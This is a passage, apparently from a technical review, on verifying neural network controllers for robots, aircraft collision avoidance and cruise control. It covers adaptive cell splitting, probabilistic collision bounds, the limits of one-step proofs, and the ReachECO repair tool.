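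With a single cell from −0.5 to 0.5, the method treats both actions as possible at every point, including a move left from 0.5 that ends at −1, inside the obstacle. The real robot never makes this move, so the alarm is false. Cutting the cell into quarters removes it. Each outer quarter has only one possible action. The quarter from −0.25 to 0 still has two, because the robot goes right at exactly 0, but even a move right from −0.25 would end at 1.25 and miss the obstacle. So cells with several actions cause no false alarms if they are small enough.

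*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* uses small cells only where they are needed. Its adaptive method starts with one cell for the whole space, uses a verifier to find the possible actions in it, and splits the cell if there is more than one, down to a minimum size. To save many calls to the verifier, the program first runs the network at the corners of each cell. If two corners get different actions, the cell needs splitting. The program also uses the actions at the corners to choose which input dimensions to split.

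For a collision-avoidance policy with four inputs, this took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid of minimum-size cells. The shortcut works best for networks with few inputs, like these, because a cell with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners.

The paper then computes an upper limit on the probability of a near collision, using a model in which the aircraft's accelerations are random. In each cell it assumes the worst of the possible actions. It also assumes that each random outcome leads to the worst of the cells that the aircraft might enter next, and this second assumption turned out to matter more. The results for a simplified version, with the intruder always descending at 90 feet per second, were:

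| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Time | Limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible actions | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where the possible next cells differ in risk by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the possible actions differ in risk by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

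Splitting cells by action alone gave a limit of 1.0 on the probability of a near collision, which guarantees nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from splitting cells whose successors differed in risk. For the full model, the limit was 0.0605 after about ten days of computing. This is high partly because the model is deliberately harsh. After an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

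Other designs avoid mixed cells. In their earlier work on greedy policies, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker add an output that is negative exactly where the policy takes a given action. They split each region until this output has a single sign or the pieces reach a minimum size. They then follow the pieces for up to seven steps, with a 20% chance that each action happens twice. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that round their inputs to a fixed grid, so each grid cell has exactly one action.

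Some over-approximation remains even then, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early closed-loop tools often had large errors of this kind. Newer tools can bound the policy and its environment together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the two as one calculation, bounds the next state directly and repeats this for each later step.

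### What a one-step proof leaves out

A designer decides which action to forbid, but a one-step proof cannot show that this action is the harmful one. For example, a robot that turns on the spot can turn towards a wall without touching it. It hits the wall if it then drives forward, and a rule against turning does not cover driving forward.

A one-step proof also doesn't show that a safe action exists. ACAS Xu property 3 forbids clear-of-conflict when an oncoming intruder is less than a second away. Even if the ownship immediately starts a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. In Julian and Kochenderfer's example, aircraft at the same height must be 500 feet apart horizontally to avoid a near collision. If the aircraft are already at the same height, none of the five advisories can restore that distance, yet Reluplex proved the property on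 every network it checked. Protecting the aircraft would require a proof that they never get into this situation, which depends on decisions made much earlier.

The same problem limits repairs. When a closed-loop check fails, blocking the last action before the failure may not be enough because, as Kresse and colleagues point out, a car may already be going too fast to brake by then. They call the states from which failure is unavoidable the *losing set*. Their tool, ReachECO, first looks for a different action at the last step. If no action helps, it goes back one step and tries again, recording the states it has proved to be in the losing set.

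Changing one action can also cause problems elsewhere, because the controller takes the same action whenever it returns to that cell. So ReachECO searches for a set of changes that work together, then reruns the reachability analysis from the earliest step they affect.

In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, starting with only the collisions as information about the losing set. The proofs hold for any number of time steps. Once the next reachable set lies entirely inside the current one, no new states can appear, so a finite calculation covers every later step. The repaired controllers also earned more reward than the originals, averaging 3,861 compared with 2,434.

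In another task, a simulated car behaved safely in all 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. In 42 seconds, ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and proved the new controller safe. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault that the tests had missed or the analysis had been too cautious.

A closed-loop proof also depends on a model of the environment, which a one-step proof does not need. If the real car brakes less well than the model assumes, the proof no longer applies. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the examples here have only a few. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for verification over several steps, so these methods are hard to compare.
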